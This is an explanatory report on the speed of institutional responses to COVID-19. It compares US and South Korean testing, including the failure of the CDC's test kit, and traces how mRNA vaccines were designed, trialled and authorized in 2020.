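# Where institutions moved fast and where they stalled during COVID-19

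## How response speed is measured, and the first months of 2020

In December 2019, people in the Chinese city of Wuhan began to fall ill with a pneumonia that was later traced to a new coronavirus. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, named the disease COVID-19 in February 2020, and by the end of that month it had reached every inhabited continent. Governments, regulators, laboratories and companies needed things that did not exist, such as a test and a vaccine, or that were in far too short supply, such as masks. Some of them did in weeks what normally takes years, while others, often in the same country and at the same time, lost months. Comparing their speed requires more than counting days.

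### Two pairs of dates

The United States had a vaccine candidate ready for its first human trial before most states could test for the coronavirus. On 24 February 2020 Moderna, a biotechnology company in Massachusetts, shipped the first vials to the US National Institutes of Health, 42 days after researchers settled on the vaccine's genetic sequence. CIDRAP's *Feds to allow state public health labs to test for COVID-19* reported that on the same day the Association of Public Health Laboratories wrote to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical products. The association, which represents US state and local laboratories, wanted its members to be allowed to make their own tests. The test kits from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, had problems, and only five states could test for the virus that day, according to Steenhuysen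 (2020), in *Tired of delays, U.S. labs ask FDA to develop their own coronavirus*.

The second pair concerns buying vaccines. On 17 April 2020, the British government launched a taskforce to buy them. The same day, the European Union's leadership published a plan for leaving lockdown that stressed joint vaccine purchasing for the first time. But the board to oversee that purchasing was not set up until 18 June, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU COVID-19 vaccine procurement* (2022).

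### Three lags

Economists had already faced this measurement problem in arguments over how governments should respond to recessions. Friedman (1948), in *A Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability*, divided the delay in any government response into three parts: from the need for action to the recognition of that need, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. He was arguing against policies that depend on officials' judgment. An automatic measure, such as unemployment insurance that pays out more when more people lose their jobs, has no recognition lag, whereas a discretionary measure has to wait until officials notice the need and decide to act. If the lags are long and variable, he argued, the stimulus may arrive after the recovery has begun and make the swings worse. The three lags were still in use in 1972, when *Fiscal-Monetary Activism* quoted them among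 the standard criticisms of activist policy.

The version used for COVID-19 keeps the first two parts and changes the third:

- **Recognition lag:** the time from the start of a problem until the responsible institution knows it must act.
- **Decision lag:** the time from knowing until an authorized decision, contract or law exists.
- **Delivery lag:** the time from the decision until a working test, dose, mask or payment reaches its user.

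Friedman's third lag ends with an effect on the economy. The delivery lag ends earlier, when the product arrives, because the effect of a test or a mask on the epidemic depends on much more than how fast the institution supplied it. Friedman noted that the recognition lag could be negative if officials forecast well enough to act before the need arose, though he thought the record of economic forecasters too poor to rely on. The recognition lag can also be negative in public health, as when a government stockpiles masks before any outbreak.

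The CDC's test shows why a description of a response as "fast" needs to specify which lag was short. The agency began work in mid-January, within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, so its recognition lag was very short. The FDA authorized the test on 4 February, according to APHL's *Tests for COVID-19*, so the decision lag was about three weeks. Kits began to arrive at around 100 public laboratories on 6 February, according to KQED, a public broadcaster in California, which would make the delivery time two days.

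But some laboratories found within days that they could not get the kit to work properly, and the CDC released a working version only in late February, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023). Because the definition counts only a working test, the delivery lag was about three weeks rather than two days.

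The CDC started work on a COVID-19 test quickly but delivered it late, so official reviewers could describe the same episode very differently. The Inspector General, the health department's internal auditor, credits the CDC with producing a viable test within two months of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence. A group of advisers to the CDC wrote that the agency "worked swiftly" on a test and, in the next sentence, that it "failed at this task".

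Measured speed depends just as much on the starting point. On 29 February the FDA changed its policy so that many more laboratories could use tests they had developed in-house. *In bid to rapidly expand coronavirus testing, U.S. agency abruptly changes rules* (Cohen, 2020) called the change dramatic. The FDA took five days counting from the laboratories' letter, or seven weeks counting from the publication of the virus's sequence.

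### Where the clock starts

Three dates serve as starting points for most of what happened in 2020.

The earliest starting point is 11 January, when China shared the virus's genome, its complete genetic sequence. Laboratories abroad could then design tests and vaccines without a sample of the virus. Moderna's own chronology, *63 days from sequence selection to Phase 1 study dosing*, starts from that date and lists a final vaccine sequence on 13 January, a first batch on 7 February and the shipment on 24 February. The first volunteer received an injection in Seattle on 16 March, according to Duke-NUS's *Clinical trial volunteer receives world's first dose of a SARS-CoV-2 vaccine* (2020). But Lythgoe (2021), in *Lessons Learned*, reports that a Chinese state laboratory had sequenced the virus about a week before Thailand found its first case, which Thailand announced on 13 January. The publication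 date is therefore the fair start for foreign laboratories, while the Chinese authorities' response should be timed from an earlier date.

On **30 January**, WHO declared a "public health emergency of international concern", the formal alarm under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country. Its committee of 15 outside experts had met on 22 and 23 January and divided equally, according to WHO's timeline (2020). Several members thought there was still too little information to declare an emergency, and the rules allowed no intermediate warning. When the committee met again, there were 98 known cases and no deaths in 18 countries outside China. (WHO's earlier timeline, which uses that day's situation report, has 82.) Some governments acted before the declaration. South Korea ordered private companies on 27 January to start making the chemicals for tests, according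 to Lythgoe, and by March 100,000 test kits were leaving the country's factories per day.

WHO first described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March. The word did not trigger the formal consequences of an emergency declaration, but many people remember this date as the beginning. Measuring from it makes responses look faster. A government that placed its first order for masks on 20 March acted nine days after WHO first used the word, but seven weeks after WHO's emergency declaration.

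Seven weeks was a long time given how fast the virus was spreading. WHO reported the 100,000th confirmed case on 7 March and more than a million cases on 4 April. Confirmed cases were therefore doubling every eight or nine days, and at that pace a three-week delay means five or six times as many. Part of the rise came from wider testing, so growth in confirmed cases is only a rough guide to growth in infections.

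### Six terms

**Emergency authorization** is a regulator's temporary permission to use a medical product on less evidence than full approval needs. In the United States, the health secretary must first determine that circumstances justify it. He did so for coronavirus tests on 4 February 2020, according to FDA's *Policy for Coronavirus Disease-2019 Tests During the Public Health Emergency*. The CDC's test received emergency authorization the same day.

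**At-risk spending** is money committed before anyone knows whether the product will work. A common form was the **advance purchase agreement**, a contract in which the buyer pays part of a product's cost early in return for the right to buy doses later. According to the European Court of Auditors, the EU's contracts set the number of doses, the price and the delivery period, and the down payment helped the manufacturer develop the vaccine. The down payment counted towards the bill if the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, recommended the vaccine; otherwise, the EU might not get all of it back. By the end of 2021, the European Commission had paid more than €2.55 billion on these terms.

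**PPE** (personal protective equipment) means masks, gowns, gloves, aprons and eye protection. An **improper payment** is one that an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount. The term covers honest error as well as fraud, so a large total does not by itself show that people stole the money. **State capacity** is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided, so two governments can pass the same law on the same day and differ in how soon anyone receives a payment.

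### Speed and success

None of the three lags measures whether an action was a good one. In the UK public inquiry's *Module 5 Report* on emergency buying, for example, Hallett (2026) criticizes the initial delay in buying PPE but accepts that officials then obtained equipment "at the speed and scale the crisis demanded". They spent about £14.9 billion on PPE, and almost £10 billion of that, two thirds, was wasted.

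Lythgoe, writing for a commission on post-pandemic policy in April 2021, thought it hard to find any case where quick action had proved a damaging mistake, and advised governments to act first and ask questions later. The British figure points to such a case, at least financially. His argument is stronger for the measures he mostly had in mind, such as travel controls and lockdowns, which, he adds, governments can relax later. Unusable gowns are harder to return. Even so, the waste does not prove that slower buying would have been better, because hospitals needed protective equipment immediately and prices were rising daily, sometimes hourly.

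Waiting can also be the right decision. In April 2020 there was talk of "immunity passports", certificates that would treat people with antibodies as safe from reinfection. A government that issued them quickly would have scored well on all three lags, but WHO advised on 24 April that the evidence for such protection was insufficient and that the certificates might increase transmission.

The European Union's vaccine purchases are harder to classify. The EU began buying later than Britain and the United States and ran short of doses in the first half of 2021, but 80 percent of its adults were fully vaccinated by the end of that year. Whether the purchases count as a failure depends on how much weight one gives to the early shortage.

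### The nine cases

The comparison uses nine cases that cover most of what people needed from institutions in 2020: tests, vaccines, equipment, hospital beds, money, information and research. Each case also needed dated records detailed enough to tell the lags apart. This tilts the selection towards the United States, Britain and the EU, where auditors and inquiries have published a great deal. Lockdowns and border closures are excluded because they deliver nothing to a user, so the delivery lag has no end point. Most of the nine cases are well known because they went very fast or very slowly, which makes them useful for studying what separates fast responses from slow ones but a poor guide to how fast an ordinary institution was.

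In the table below, tests and vaccine development are timed from the release of the viral genome. The other rows are timed from an early official act, so their intervals leave out any time lost before it. "Delivery" has a looser meaning in two rows, where it refers to the first criminal charges for fraud and the launch of a trial for research. The table uses commonly reported dates, some of them approximate, for ventilators and field hospitals, income support, fraud, the arrival of newly bought PPE, and the first vaccinations outside trials.

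| Case | Start date | First delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus tests (United States) | 11 January 2020: genome published | 6 February: first kits, some unusable; late February: working kits |
| Vaccine development | 11 January 2020: genome published | 16 March: first trial dose; 8 December: first British dose outside trials |
| Buying vaccines (UK and EU) | 17 April 2020: UK taskforce; 18 June: EU steering board | December 2020 in both |
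| PPE (UK) | February 2020: stockpiles opened | Spring 2020: newly bought items |
| Ventilators and field hospitals (UK) | Late March 2020: plan for a London field hospital | Early April 2020: first patients |
| Income support (United States) | 27 March 2020: relief law signed | Mid-April 2020: first direct payments |
| Fraud in relief programs (United States) | Early April 2020: emergency business loans open | May 2020: first criminal charges |
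| Data and official guidance (WHO on masks) | 29 January 2020: first mask advice | 6 April: new section on masks for healthy people |
| Research funding and clinical trials (WHO) | 11–12 February 2020: global research forum | 18 March: launch of the Solidarity treatment trial |

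## Coronavirus tests in the United States and South Korea

The United States and South Korea confirmed their first coronavirus cases on the same day, 20 January 2020, and issued their first emergency authorizations for a coronavirus test on 4 February. Three days later, 47 South Korean medical institutions began testing patients. Meanwhile, many American laboratories found that the CDC's new test kit falsely detected the virus in purified water.

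### How the test works

The CDC's kit used the polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which repeatedly copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. The laboratory extracts genetic material from a patient's swab and adds two kinds of short DNA strands. **Primers** attach to the ends of the chosen stretch and mark where the copying starts. A **probe** attaches between them and carries a dye that glows only after the copying breaks the probe apart, so the sample starts to glow if the virus is present.

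Each cycle of copying roughly doubles the amount of material, and the CDC's instructions counted any glow that appeared within 40 cycles. Forty doublings turn one molecule into about a trillion. This lets the test detect a tiny amount of virus, but it also lets a tiny amount of stray material ruin the test. According to the *Summary of the Findings* (2020) by the Department of Health and Human Services' Office of the General Counsel, one person walking between work areas could have carried enough material to contaminate a kit.

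Laboratories therefore run two controls. The positive control contains the viral sequence and should glow. The **negative control** is often purified water and should never glow. If it glows, something is wrong with the test, and the laboratory can't trust a patient's positive result.

The CDC's kit tested for three stretches of one viral gene, called N1, N2 and N3, with separate primers and a probe for each. N1 and N2 were specific to the new virus. N3 also matched related coronaviruses and served as a backup in case the new one mutated. A sample that glowed for only one or two was inconclusive, and the laboratory had to repeat the test. A faulty N3 could make an uninfected person's result inconclusive instead of negative.

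### The CDC's kit, January to March

On 7 January the CDC gave the job of developing a test to its Respiratory Virus Diagnostic Laboratory, because it already covered SARS and MERS, two earlier coronavirus diseases. The laboratory was a research group of two or three scientists with an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's 2023 audit of the CDC. On 15 January its lead scientist told managers that the work would need about 20 more people. About 13 joined, some part-time.

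A second CDC laboratory, the Core Lab, made the primers and probes. The lead laboratory also needed synthetic pieces of the viral sequence to check that the test worked, since the CDC had no patient samples yet. Outside suppliers could not deliver them quickly enough. The Core Lab did not normally make viral sequence and test ingredients at the same time in the same laboratory, because the sequence can contaminate the ingredients. It refused at first to make the pieces, then agreed under time pressure and used separate rooms and machines. It made the first pieces on 14 and 15 January.

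The Core Lab produced the ingredients for the final kits around 23 to 27 January and passed them to the lead laboratory for checks on 28 January. A third laboratory filled the vials and, on 1 February, assembled the kits. It was told that they would leave for the distribution center the next day, before the final quality checks were complete. The FDA received the CDC's full application on 3 February and authorized the test a day later.

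The CDC learned of the problem around 8 February. Two days later it told the FDA that 10 public health laboratories had trouble with N3, and by 12 February the number was 26. A few laboratories also had trouble with N1. No patient appears to have received a wrong result, because each laboratory had to verify the kit before using it.

The CDC and the FDA arranged for private contractors to make new kits. Meanwhile, on 15 February, the CDC began to consider letting laboratories use the old kits without N3. The FDA agreed to this on 26 February, after the CDC supplied data showing that leaving out N3 would not make the results less reliable. *US CDC Real-Time Reverse Transcription PCR Panel* (Lu et al., 2020) later reported a check on 2,437 specimens, in which every positive and negative result stayed the same without N3 and one specimen was inconclusive. Many of the laboratories that had been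 waiting since early February therefore already had enough working material to test patients, but needed evidence and permission to leave out the N3 vial.

### What the investigations found

The investigators disagreed about what was wrong with the kit. The department's lawyers interviewed nine CDC employees and contractors and concluded in June 2020 that N3 was probably contaminated. They thought this most likely happened after 28 January, when the lead laboratory handled the bulk ingredients where it had repeatedly used positive control material. An FDA official who inspected the laboratories in late February also blamed contamination and judged the design sound.

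CDC scientists tested the kits themselves and reached a different answer. In *Analysis of the initial lot of the CDC 2019-Novel Coronavirus*, Lee, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran the test on virus-free samples and sequenced whatever it had copied. They found contamination in N1, where the copied material carried four small changes that matched a synthetic sequence the CDC had made at about the same time. They found no contamination in N3, but its probe and one of its primers could stick to each other, and the reaction then copied the pair and produced a glow without any virus. In the distributed kits, N3 gave a false signal in 97 percent of the virus-free samples, compared with 2 percent for N1.

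The sequencing is better evidence than the interviews, particularly for N3, which caused most of the trouble. Lee and colleagues worked for the CDC, but the design flaw they reported reflects poorly on the agency. Their explanation is still incomplete, because N3 ingredients with the same design, both from a commercial supplier and from the CDC's own early batch, gave false signals only 0.5 to 2 percent of the time. They suspect that the ingredients, once combined in one tube, deteriorated with age and with freezing and thawing, but they acknowledge that they do not know what determines the rate of false signals.

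The evidence is clearer on why nobody caught the fault before the kits shipped. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that the lead laboratory had no written procedures for developing a test kit and that the CDC's emergency plans did not cover it either. The lead scientist had to write the procedures while developing the test. Staff worked with two incompatible document systems and ended up with about four versions of the quality-control instructions. They checked the first batch against one version, sent the FDA another and gave the public laboratories a third.

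Supervision was also weak. The CDC began an agency-wide emergency response on 21 January and set up a laboratory task force, but the task force only passed progress reports between the scientists and the leadership. Managers asked about deadlines. They told the auditors that they had trusted the scientists with the rest because most of the managers were not scientists.

The CDC's influenza laboratory knew how to manufacture tests because it produces a flu test every year. The lead scientist on the coronavirus test started from its procedures and asked for its staff. The influenza laboratory is an example of **existing machinery**, meaning the staff, data, legal powers and routines already running before a crisis. But the CDC assigned emergency tests to whichever laboratory studied the disease, so a research group had to manufacture the coronavirus test.

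### Why other laboratories could not fill the gap

Hospitals, universities and commercial laboratories in the United States often develop tests for their own use. The FDA does not normally require them to obtain approval first, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2021). But the FDA's policy has been that these tests need emergency authorization once the health secretary has opened the way for such authorizations, as he did on 4 February. The FDA reasoned that a faulty test does more harm in an epidemic, but the policy imposed a new requirement on laboratories just as the country needed them. Amesh Adalja of Johns Hopkins University said the emergency had "increased regulations on diagnostics" while easing the way for vaccines and antiviral drugs (Taipei Times, 2020).

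The FDA took only one day to review the CDC's test. Qualifying for review was harder, because an applicant had to show that its test worked on clinical samples, and almost nobody outside the CDC had any. In a survey of test developers in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), 173 of the 226 who had looked for such material said it was at least somewhat challenging to get. Most developers had limited access to it until the middle or end of March. Many laboratories did not know that they could apply.

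The FDA was also slow to notice how bad things were. It dealt with test developers, not the laboratories using the tests, so it assumed that dozens of public laboratories were running the CDC's kit. Press reports suggested otherwise. When the FDA asked on 21 February, the CDC replied that only seven were using it, but that these and its own laboratory in Atlanta were meeting the country's needs. The letter from the Association of Public Health Laboratories arrived three days later. The FDA had known since 10 February that some kits were failing, so about two weeks of the delivery lag were a second recognition lag, this time in recognizing that the first solution had failed.

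On 29 February the FDA began letting laboratories qualified for complex testing use their own tests on patients before applying for authorization. A laboratory had to validate its test and notify the FDA by email, and then had 15 business days to submit its application. The FDA also asked for fewer patient samples and accepted more artificial ones, which laboratories make by adding viral material to human specimens. Seven laboratories used the policy in its first week, 65 had used it by late March, and 245 had by 11 May.

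Stephen Hahn, the FDA's commissioner, defended its earlier caution by arguing that wildly inaccurate tests would be worse than none. What happened with antibody tests, which look for signs of a past infection, gives his argument some support. On 16 March the FDA allowed developers to sell these tests without authorization, provided that they had validated the test and notified the agency. By the end of April, 164 commercially made antibody tests were on the market under this policy, some of them problematic, and on 4 May the FDA began to require commercial manufacturers to apply for authorization. The policy of 29 February was more careful, because it covered only qualified laboratories and postponed the review instead of abolishing it.

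The argument over laboratories' own tests continued after the first emergency. In August 2020 HHS announced in *Rescission of Guidances and Other Informal Issuances Concerning Premarket Review* that the FDA would not require review of such tests without first going through a formal rulemaking. The next administration reversed that policy for COVID-19 tests in November 2021, according to the American Hospital Association (2021).

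### What South Korea had changed after MERS

South Korea had already had its own testing failure. In May 2015, a businessman returned from the Middle East with MERS and visited several hospitals before anyone recognized the disease. The outbreak reached 186 cases and killed 38 people. Five patients accounted for 153 of the infections, according to *Biodefense and emergency use authorization* (Kim, 2022). That concentration made early diagnosis look like the most valuable thing the state could provide.

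At first only the national disease agency could test for MERS. It added 17 local government laboratories on 30 May, and commercial laboratories and hospitals in the first week of June, shortly before cases began to fall. The private laboratories had no approved test, so they had to use products sold for research, and officials lost time working out which of these were accurate.

The government's remedy was to add two clauses to the enforcement regulations of the Medical Device Act. They let the medical products regulator exempt a diagnostic test from the normal examination if the head of the disease agency asks for it in an emergency. The government first used this power in August 2016, for MERS and Zika virus tests. The disease agency also set up a standing group with private experts and kept running exercises. On 17 December 2019, two dozen specialists worked through an imaginary outbreak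 in which a South Korean family caught an unknown pneumonia in China, Shin reported in *South Korea's emergency exercise in December facilitated coronavirus testing, containment*.

When the real virus came, the agency first passed its own test to local government laboratories, which let the country run about 2,000 tests a day. On 27 January, when the country had four known cases, officials called representatives of more than 20 companies to a meeting in a Seoul train station. Lythgoe described the outcome as an order to start production, but a laboratory specialist who attended remembered something closer to an offer, in which officials said that emergency authorization was coming and the companies should hurry. One of the companies, Seegene, told the Korea Biomedical Review that it had already started work in mid-January, using the published viral sequence.

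In 10 days, South Korea went from inviting applications for coronavirus test kits to having medical institutions qualified to test, according to *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (2025) by Park, Kim and Lee, who work for the country's disease agency. The agency invited the applications on 28 January and published its own test method the next day, so manufacturers knew what they had to match. The agency and a professional society then compared the submitted products with that method, and the first authorization, for a kit from Kogene Biotech, followed on 4 February. Medical institutions that wanted to test had to complete training and pass a proficiency test, and 47 had done so by 7 February. Daily capacity rose to 20,000 tests.

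South Korea still accepted some risk. Lee Hyukmin, the specialist at the train station meeting, conceded that a kit approved in a week would not be as good as one that had a year of trials. After the kits were in use, more than 100 laboratories cross-checked their results, according to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development*. The precautions were lighter than usual, but the state did much of the checking itself instead of leaving it all to the companies.

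Kim attributes the two countries' results to the events that led to their laws. The United States created emergency authorization in 2004, after the anthrax letters of 2001, to distribute drugs and vaccines after an attack. South Korea created its version to find infected people. This history helps explain what officials in each country had rehearsed, but it explains less about the delay, because the American law was broader and also covered tests. Under that law, the FDA could have authorized several tests on 4 February if several developers had been ready to apply.

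### Tests per head

By about 17 March, South Korea had tested more than 290,000 people, while American public and private laboratories had run about 60,000 tests. South Korea, with a population of roughly 52 million, had tested about 5,600 people per million. The United States, with roughly 330 million, had run about 180 tests per million, a ratio of about 30 to 1. Because one person can have several tests, this comparison slightly understates the gap in people tested.

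| Date in 2020 | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | First confirmed case | First confirmed case |
| 27–28 January | CDC begins checking ingredients for its kit | Officials meet test makers and invite applications |
| 4 February | FDA authorizes the CDC's kit | First company's kit authorized |
| 7–8 February | First reports that the kit fails | 47 medical institutions begin testing |
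| 12 February | 26 laboratories have reported trouble with N3 | Second company's kit authorized |
| 20–21 February | Seven public health laboratories use the CDC's kit | Testing of about 9,000 members of a church in Daegu begins |
| About 17 March | About 180 tests per million people | About 5,600 people tested per million |

South Korea had found about 8,000 infections by then and the United States about 7,000, so a difference in the size of the epidemics does not explain the gap. South Korea had tested about 36 people for every case it found, while the United States had run about nine tests per case. For weeks the CDC had recommended testing only people who had recently been to an affected area or had contact with a known case.

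The CDC's contractors and other suppliers released more than a million tests under its authorization in the first week of March and more than five million in the second, but laboratories had run only about 60,000 by the middle of the month. The laboratories reported shortages of other supplies and of trained staff. If the delivery lag ends when a test reaches a patient, it was longer than the three weeks it took to repair the kit.

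### Was two months slow?

The CDC can reasonably defend its test as a respectable result for a small, overstretched laboratory. It distributed a working kit about seven weeks after China published the viral genome, which it says was faster than for earlier diseases. The basic design worked well once N3 was removed, and contractors used it to make millions of tests in March. New York State's health department obtained its own authorization on 29 February by showing that its test performed as well as the CDC's.

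But the CDC's test was the only one authorized until 29 February, and the federal government had no plan for what to do if it failed. First attempts at a new test often fail. Of the companies that South Korea invited to the train station, only Kogene had a working kit at first, so the government would also have had to wait if it had relied on one of the others. Instead, South Korea used a **portfolio approach**, which means backing several candidates at once because most are expected to fail, and by mid-March it had five approved suppliers. The CDC took three weeks to repair its kit, which is not unusually long for a technical problem, but the delay did so much harm because almost everyone else had to wait for the repair.

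It is less clear how much time a second source would have saved. Only seven laboratories started testing in the first week after the FDA relaxed its rules, and validation samples were even scarcer in early February. If the FDA had adopted the same policy on 4 February, a few more laboratories would probably have been testing by the middle of the month, which would have helped but fallen far short of a national network. South Korea could not have built a national network in 10 days without practice, since the same steps took about 60 days when it first went through them, for Zika in 2016.

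## How vaccines were designed, tested and authorized within a year

Vaccine developers started work from the same viral genome that the CDC used to design its test. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settled on a vaccine in two days, and the FDA authorized it 340 days later, on 18 December 2020. Developing and approving a new vaccine can take 10 to 20 years, according to Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*.

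### Two days of design

A vaccine trains the immune system on a harmless version or piece of a virus. For a coronavirus, the obvious piece is the spike protein, which sits on the virus's surface and lets it enter human cells. Manufacturers have traditionally grown the virus itself or produced one of its proteins in living cells. A messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccine skips that step by delivering a molecule with the instructions for a protein, which the vaccinated person's own cells then make.

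Designing such a vaccine mostly means writing out a genetic sequence. The spike is a chain of 1,273 amino acids, each specified by three letters of genetic code, so its instructions are about 3,800 letters long. The published genome contained all of them, so Moderna didn't need a sample of the virus.

Most of the other technology in the mRNA vaccines already existed. mRNA breaks down quickly and does not easily enter cells, so manufacturers wrap it in a tiny ball of fat called a lipid nanoparticle. Cells also tend to react to foreign mRNA as a sign of infection. *mRNA vaccines in the prevention and treatment of diseases* reports that Moderna's vaccine and the one from Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech both replace one of mRNA's four building blocks with a modified version that limits this reaction. A developer can keep the particle and the modified building block when it switches to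 mRNA that encodes a different protein.

One choice did require knowledge of coronaviruses. The spike changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell, and the most useful antibodies recognize the shape it has beforehand. An unstabilized spike can change shape too early and train the immune system on the wrong one. The remedy is to replace the amino acids at positions 986 and 987 with proline, which is unusually stiff and holds a bend in the chain in place. The altered spike also withstood temperatures about 10°C higher, and laboratory cells produced three to five times as much of it, according to *Cavity-Filling Mutations as a Strategy to Stabilize Prefusion Viral Fusion Proteins*.

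Researchers had worked out this change on the MERS virus and published it in 2017. In January 2020 they lined up the new virus's sequence with those of its relatives, found the matching position and made the same swap.

### The research behind the two days

The MERS work drew on earlier research into other viruses. In 2013 scientists stabilized a surface protein of respiratory syncytial virus, a common cause of lung infections in infants, and vaccines with the stabilized protein later produced stronger immune responses in early trials. Work on mRNA went back further. It took several decades to reach the first human trial of an mRNA influenza vaccine of this type, in 2015, according to *An Update on mRNA-Based Viral Vaccines*. The US military's research agency awarded Moderna a grant of up to $24.6 million for its mRNA technology in 2013, according to *COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021) by the Government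 Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress.

Hughes (2025), who manages Moderna's British business, told the UK inquiry that Moderna and NIH had already done laboratory and animal research on vaccines against MERS and Nipah, another dangerous virus. They had also planned to test how fast Moderna could get a new vaccine ready for a clinical trial, and in early 2020 they redirected that project to the coronavirus.

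Like South Korea's standing group of test experts, this preparation was in place before the pandemic, but it suited a particular kind of virus. Scientists published the genome of HIV in 1985, and four decades later there is still no vaccine against it. Even for the coronavirus, the design was a well-informed bet, since no regulator had ever licensed an mRNA vaccine for any disease.

### Where the rest of the year went

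Moderna took 63 days to get from a final vaccine design to its first volunteer. Another 133 days passed before its large trial began on 27 July, and 126 more before it announced the trial's main result and applied for authorization on 30 November. The FDA authorized the vaccine 18 days later. Testing the vaccine in people took three quarters of the total time.

Trials usually have three phases. Phase 1 checks safety in a few dozen healthy volunteers, and phase 2 extends the test to a few hundred people. In phase 3, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo, then wait to see how many in each group fall ill. Moderna's phase 3 trial enrolled more than 30,000 people. By the main analysis, 185 people in the placebo group had developed COVID-19, compared with 11 in the vaccine group. The two groups were about the same size, so the efficacy was roughly 1 − 11/185, or 94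 percent. Efficacy in Pfizer's trial was 95 percent. The FDA had asked for at least 50 percent, with a margin of error that did not extend below 30 percent.

Such a trial finishes sooner when its participants catch the disease faster. The organizers made the trials big enough to finish within about six months and looked for sites where the virus was spreading. A severe American epidemic that autumn also sped up the trials, so institutions were not responsible for all of their speed.

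The table combines the Moderna dates that Hughes gives and GAO's dates for the US authorizations with commonly reported dates for the other steps.

| Step | Pfizer and BioNTech | Moderna |
|---|---|---|
| First trial dose | 23 April 2020 | 16 March 2020 |
| Phase 3 begins | 27 July | 27 July |
| First phase 3 result | 9 November | 16 November |
| Application to the FDA | 20 November | 30 November |
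| UK authorization | 2 December | 8 January 2021 |
| US authorization | 11 December | 18 December |
| EU authorization | 21 December | 6 January 2021 |

### Which steps became shorter

Vaccine companies normally finish one stage before they pay for the next, because each stage is expensive and shows whether the next is worth trying. In 2020 they overlapped the stages. Moderna committed to phase 2 while still collecting phase 1 data. Every company in the US program that had started phase 3 by January 2021 did so before completing phase 1, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021).

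The companies also shortened the pauses between stages. One told GAO that it normally spends about six months reviewing phase 2 data before starting phase 3, but that this time it took three weeks. At least half of the six companies began human trials before finishing some of their animal studies. They ran those studies alongside the trials or relied on data from earlier vaccines that used the same technology. One company had more than 10 earlier animal safety studies. All six still tested their vaccine on a small group before giving it to thousands.

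One company said it had no time to find the lowest effective dose, so it chose a tolerable dose with the best chance of working, accepting that it might be higher than necessary. A smaller dose could have stretched the scarce supply. In Moderna's phase 2 trial, whose results came out in February 2021, both 50 and 100 micrograms produced strong immune responses. But the phase 3 trial had tested only 100 micrograms, the dose that was authorized, so nobody knew in December 2020 whether half as much would protect people equally well.

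Regulators also had less long-term safety data than usual. A full US license application typically includes at least six months of follow-up after the last dose, but the December authorizations were based on a median of about two months. Most side effects appear within six weeks, according to the FDA. The trials were also too small to detect very rare ones. If 15,000 people receive a vaccine and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 5,000. Early US monitoring found 11.1 severe allergic reactions per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's. In April 2021, US agencies recommended pausing use of Janssen's vaccine after six reports of a rare and severe type of blood clot. Following the same volunteers for another four months would probably not have revealed such rare problems.

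### Operation Warp Speed

The US health and defense departments launched Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020 with a goal of 300 million vaccine doses, the first of them by January 2021. Its chief adviser Moncef Slaoui and head of vaccines Matthew Hepburn set out the strategy in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that August. According to an extract in Guts and Growth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*, they wanted two candidates using each of four vaccine technologies. They expected each candidate to have promising early data, to be able to enter phase 3 between July and November, and to suit production of more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

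The operation ended up with six candidates on three technologies. Two used mRNA, two used a harmless virus to carry the spike's gene into cells, and two consisted of the spike protein itself. The protein approach was slower but had already been used in licensed vaccines, so it offered a fallback if the newer ones failed. The FDA had authorized three of the six by the end of February 2021. It did not authorize Novavax's protein vaccine until July 2022, and it never authorized AstraZeneca's vaccine.

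Between March and November 2020, the government awarded about $12.8 billion for development and an initial 600 million doses. Five of the six companies could be paid for reaching production milestones before their vaccines were authorized. Moderna, for example, received $430 million for development in April and a $1.2 billion production contract in August, which offered an extra $3 per dose if the vaccine was authorized by the end of January 2021. If the vaccine failed, the government could cancel the contract but would not recover everything it had spent. This at-risk spending removed the usual reason to wait until trials were over before starting large-scale manufacturing.

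The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw the expansion of vaccine factories, and the State Department sped up visas for technicians who could install foreign equipment. Federal officials used the 1950 Defense Production Act to put 18 supply contracts ahead of other customers' orders. Even so, one plant waited 4 to 12 weeks for materials that had previously shipped within a week.

Early manufacturing allowed Americans to begin receiving the vaccine on 14 December, three days after the FDA authorized it. But Slaoui's prediction of "a few hundred million doses" by the end of 2020 was too high by a factor of about ten, according to BioCentury. By 31 January companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what they had agreed to supply by the end of March.

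It is hard to say how much Operation Warp Speed accelerated the science. Moderna's vaccine had already been in human trials for two months when the operation began, although the US health department was already funding the company. Pfizer finished first without US development money, but it had a $1.95 billion US order, payable only for doses of an authorized vaccine, and its partner BioNTech had a German government grant. The case that the operation made a difference is stronger for Moderna, which had no product on the market, and for the number of doses available in early 2021.

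### Rolling review and the FDA's three weeks

Regulators usually wait for a complete application, but in a **rolling review** they examine trial data as it arrives. Moderna began sending data to Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) at the end of October, a month before it had its main phase 3 result. This meant the MHRA could work through the laboratory and early trial data while the large phase 3 trial was still running.

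The MHRA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December under Britain's form of emergency authorization, before any other regulator, and a hospital in Coventry gave the first dose outside a trial six days later. Some people suspected that the MHRA had lowered its standards under political pressure. The MHRA (2025) rejected this and argued that the vaccines had probably received more scrutiny than usual. It was defending its own work, but it cited Stephen Evans, an expert witness to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. A lawyer for the inquiry likewise said its expert evidence had found that rolling review did not make the vaccines less safe or effective (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025).

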